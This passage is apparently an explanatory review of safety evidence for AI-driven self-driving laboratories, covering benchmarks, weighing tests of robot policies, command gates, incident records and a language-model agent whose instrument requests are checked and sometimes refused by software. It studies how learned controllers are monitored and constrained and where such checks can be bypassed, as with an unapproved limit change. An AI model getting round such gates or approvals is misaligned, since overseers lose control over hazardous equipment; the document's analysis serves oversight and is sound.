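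GPT-4o helped write the questions, which may have affected its score, although experts checked them. Most models did about equally well on image questions taken from university courses and on those written for the benchmark, which is some evidence against a large bias.

The models in these results date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores do not show how well current models would do. Zhou and colleagues urge researchers to run the benchmark on a model before deploying it. The published questions may be in a newer model's training data, so a laboratory should add some unpublished questions about its own equipment.

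LABSHIELD, published by Sun, Chi and colleagues in March 2026, is closer to a test of planning. According to *Labference*, it tests whether models recognise hazards and plan safely, using questions based on several camera views. The models do not control a robot, so a good score would not show that a robot could carry out the safe plan.

*Labference*, dated 2 November 2026, tests behaviour in a simulator. Its main tasks are loading a centrifuge, weighing, and retrieving a tube after its rack has moved, but its first results cover only weighing. In that task, an unknown sample sits on a balance, and the robot must reach a target weight by adding one of four standard weights. If the balance reads 170 g and the target is 180 g, the robot should add the 10 g weight.

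Two vision-language-action models were each fine-tuned on 180 demonstrations and attempted this task 50 times. π0.5 chose the correct weight in 20% of attempts and completed the task in 16%. GR00T-N1.5 chose correctly in 18% and completed the task in 8%. A random choice among the four weights would be correct 25% of the time, so neither model showed any sign of using the balance reading. In the 170 g case, π0.5 added 100 g instead of 10 g. The same tenfold error in weighing reagent for the example reactor would turn a planned 0.02 mol into 0.20 mol and increase the possible temperature rise from 1 K to 10 K.

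The GPT-driven system that chose correctly in all ten of its trials needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for about 50 seconds of movement. The benchmark's simulator pauses while a model computes, but a real reaction would continue. The weighing results are evidence about reliability but do not measure safety directly, because they include no rate of safety violations.

### Whether safety knowledge predicts safe action

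*Safe-SDL* uses the LabSafety Bench results to argue that laboratories need gates, reasoning that gates would be unnecessary if models reliably made safe decisions. The results show gaps in the models' knowledge, but they come from written answers and do not measure decisions during a run. Even a model with a perfect score would need a gate, because a stuck sensor can give it the wrong information.

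A controller can act safely without safety knowledge. Brandner and Lucia's recipe-based controllers cannot answer a question about thermal runaway, yet they broke no limits in 50 test batches. Even a correct decision can fail in execution. The GPT-driven weighing system failed twice, apparently because weights slipped from its gripper. The same failure with a bottle of acid could cause a spill.

Knowledge might still predict which language models act safely. To find out, testers would have to measure knowledge and action in the same situations. *Labference* proposes matched pairs of scenes that have the same instruction but differ in one fact that should change the robot's choice. For rule 4, the instrument door could be open in one scene and closed in the other. Testers would ask the model whether the arm may enter, then let the model control the arm. Without the open-door scenes, a model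 that never moved the arm would get a perfect score.

Suppose a model answers correctly in 90 of 100 closed-door scenes. If it keeps the arm out in 63 of those 90 scenes and in 7 of the other 10, it acts safely 70% of the time whether or not its answer was right, so its knowledge score would not help predict its behaviour. If it instead keeps the arm out in 70 of the 90 and in none of the other 10, the overall rate is still 70%, but it acts safely only in scenes where it answered correctly, so teaching it more about doors might help.

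### Accidents, near misses and their causes

Zhou and colleagues cite US figures for accidental chemical releases between April 2020 and July 2024, which include 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries. These figures are not specific to automated laboratories, so they do not measure how often learned controllers cause accidents. Following a language model's advice can also hurt people when no automated equipment is involved. In a survey at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% of graduate researchers said they regularly used language models for experimental design and details.

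*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and calls for safeguards against everything from near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to catastrophic failures. Published cases vary widely in how much the controller contributed.

| Event | Immediate cause | Role of a learned system |
|---|---|---|
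| The glass door of the Hein Lab's dosing device broke | A script left out the command to open it | None, because people wrote the scripts |
| Delley and colleagues' workstation dispensed about 41% too much liquid | Dye remained inside the pipette tips | An AI agent used the workstation, and its simulation did not include the leftover dye |
| A synthesis continued with the wrong product | A by-product had the same mass as the intended product | The system relied on the wrong identification |
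| An ethanol pipeline exploded at GMFC Labs in India in 2023 | Static electricity built up | Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to conventional risks |
| Simulated robots moved the wrong weight | The policies chose the wrong object | The learned controllers made the error |

The clearest failure of a learned controller in this table happened in simulation. This is only weak evidence that real laboratories have had few such failures, because laboratories may not publish them.

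*Safe-SDL* says that "documented" deployments have reported four types of incident:

- reactions that overheated under conditions recommended by AI
- robot collisions caused by incomplete spatial models or blocked sensors
- misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures
- departures from protocol that compromised containment in biological experiments

The list gives no sources, dates, sites or counts, so an outsider cannot tell how many events it summarises or whether anyone was hurt. Only the first type clearly involves an AI decision. A blocked sensor could cause a collision under a hand-written script, and a person could have put the wrong label on a bottle. All four types are plausible and would be useful prompts for a hazard analysis, but they cannot support an estimate of how often learned controllers fail.

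### What an outsider can check in the catalyst case

*Safe-SDL* gives more detail about the catalyst case, in which a gate rejected a single large dose. The paper gives the order of events and claims that the gate prevented a thermal runaway, but it does not name the reaction, the reactor or the site, and it provides no log. Without knowing the chemicals and quantities, a chemist cannot check whether the predicted spike to 300 °C is plausible.

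The case appears as an illustrated timeline with temperature curves. According to the paper, image-generation tools helped produce its conceptual diagrams and workflow illustrations, so the curves may not show measurements. Even a genuine log of the rejected command would show only that the gate had blocked it. The claim that the dose would have caused a runaway depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

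*Safe-SDL* presents the case in its discussion of chemical work on UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories. None of the four case studies in *UniLabOS* (2025) includes this intervention. The closest is an organic synthesis that begins with the addition of a Grignard reagent, a reaction that gives off heat. That case study reports 5.3 g of product and a purity test, but no blocked command.

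The two papers also use the abbreviation CRUTD for different procedures. In *Safe-SDL*, it stands for "create, read, undergo, test, do" and includes a simulation before each operation. In *UniLabOS*, it stands for "create, read, update, transfer, delete", which are operations on the laboratory's record of its materials. *UniLabOS* also checks transfers beforehand and confirms them afterwards, and its software can simulate commands to find collisions and other problems. The system could therefore support a gate like the one in *Safe-SDL*, but this is not evidence that such a gate has stopped a runaway there.

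*UniLabOS* also describes a water electrolysis run in which dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, which threatened to damage the catalyst. The software switched from a constant current of 1.5 A to a constant voltage of 1.82 V, and the current fell to about 0.69 A. When the water quality recovered, the software switched back. This case is easier to assess because the paper reports the trigger, the command and the measured response, so another laboratory could try to reproduce it. But it was a single demonstration, and it protected equipment rather than people.

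### An agent with limited authority

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 20 November 2026) provides a much fuller operating record. It describes a language-model agent that uses a real instrument to separate chemical mixtures and identify their components by mass. The experiment compared six oxidant systems for making an organic dye, using a plate of 28 wells, including four controls, with 0.2 mL in each well.

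| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which oxidants and amounts to test | The agent made a proposal, and chemists reviewed it |
| How to prepare the reactions | People |
| Measurement method, injection volume, permitted wells and number of injections | The agent drafted limits, and the researcher approved them |
| When the agent could start using the instrument | The researcher |
| Whether to measure every well | The researcher |
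| Order of measurements, and which to repeat | The agent |
| What the results meant, and which samples had failed | The agent, with chemists checking its interpretation afterwards |

The agent could not send commands directly to the instrument. Software checked each request against the approved limits, confirmed that the sample existed, and then checked the measurement method and whether the instrument was free. After the researcher approved the limits, the agent did not need permission for each measurement. During one period of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

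The agent made 465 tool calls during the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, or 2.6%. Those calls include data analysis and literature searches, so the percentage understates how often the checks affected attempts to use the instrument. Ten of the 12 concerned individual wells, while 31 of the agent's injections went ahead. By that count, the software refused or deferred roughly a quarter of the agent's attempts to use the instrument.

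Most of these refusals prevented duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument. In the case most relevant to the agent's authority to act, the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had enabled it. The software blocked the request, and the agent asked the researcher to be enabled. Liu and colleagues say that their checks are operational and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. An approved method applied to a permitted well could therefore pass even if the sample was dangerous.

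The record also contains a governance failure. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record without approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so anyone comparing only the final total with the original limit would have missed the bypassed approval.

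The runs did not test whether the software would block an unapproved method, because the agent never submitted one. They also did not test the emergency stop, which nobody used. The agent did not start any reactions, so its record provides little evidence about how it would control a reactor.

Liu and colleagues later replayed the measurements in a simulator with different injection limits, using Claude Opus 5 as the model. The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. In the one replay with a limit of 28, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well at its 21st injection. A limit meant as a safeguard may therefore also change how an agent works, although one replay is not enough to establish this.

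### Interpreting an accident-free record

A laboratory that reports "no accidents" should also report how many runs it completed, which hazards arose, and how many commands its gate blocked. Suppose two laboratories each complete 1,000 batches in the example reactor without an accident. The cooling never fails in laboratory A but fails 20 times in laboratory B, where the controller responds safely each time. If those failures are typical and independent, laboratory B can claim with 95% confidence that its controller mishandles fewer than about 14% of cooling failures. Laboratory A can't claim any such limit from its record, because its controller never had to respond to a cooling failure.

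The number of blocked commands shows how much of the safety came from the controller. Suppose laboratory B's gate normally catches 95% of unsafe commands and blocked 40. The controller probably sent about 42, so around two reached the equipment without causing an accident. The laboratory's accident-free record is then mostly evidence about the gate, and the controller would be much less safe without it. A record with no blocked commands is hard to interpret unless the laboratory can show that the gate was on and had been tested.

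*Safe-SDL* recommends giving a system more autonomy after enough successful operations without an incident, typically hundreds. But 300 such operations are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 1%, or nearly one failure a day in a laboratory that performs 100 operations a day. The operations also need to include the hazards the system will face with more autonomy, since successful weighing is little evidence of how a controller will handle a cooling failure.

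### What a shared incident record should contain

*Safe-SDL* proposes that laboratories share anonymised safety data, and suggests an international reporting system like those in aviation and nuclear power. Its proposed measures include incidents per operating hour, false alarms, and the time between detecting a hazard and acting on it. Hours alone are a poor measure of exposure, because an hour of stirring water counts as much as an hour of dosing a reactive chemical. For rates to be meaningful, the record should also count how often each hazard arose, and laboratories without incidents should report their figures too.

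The following invented entry describes a near miss in the example reactor.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 412 batches with this controller version, including 9 stirrer faults |
| Equipment and chemistry | Half-litre reactor, with reagent that releases 100 kJ/mol |
| Controller | Version 12, with unchanged weights |
| Command | Dose at 0.10 mol/min, passed unchanged by the gate |
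| Sensor readings | 72 °C, with normal current to the stirrer motor |
| Actual state | Detached stirrer paddle and 0.20 mol of unreacted reagent |
| Response | The operator stopped the pump after two minutes. The gate and interlock did not act. |
| Outcome | No injury or damage, but a cooling failure could have heated the vessel to 82 °C |
| Cause | A loose paddle, and a gate that checked motor current instead of mixing |
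| Correction | The gate now stops dosing if the vessel does not warm as expected |

A record limited to accidents would omit this event. If the record had no separate field for the cause, readers might blame the learned controller, even though its command was reasonable given the sensor readings and retraining it would not fix the paddle.

The laboratory should also keep the complete log behind each entry. Liu and colleagues counted 12 refusals in an exported log and report one more after the export, so the period that a count covers needs to be clear. *Safe-SDL* recommends signing logs cryptographically. A signature can reveal later changes to a log but not whether the original readings were right, so in the example, an unaltered log would still show the stirrer running normally.

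Reporting rules can discourage honest records. *Safe-SDL* encourages people to report near misses without fear of blame, but it also says that a system should automatically lose autonomy after a safety incident or a broken limit. Staff who depend on the system would have a reason to leave minor events out of their reports. A laboratory could reduce this problem by having the monitoring software record these events automatically.

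Anonymisation can also remove too much. Other laboratories can learn from the example without knowing where it happened, but they need the heat of reaction and the amount of unreacted reagent to check the 82 °C figure.
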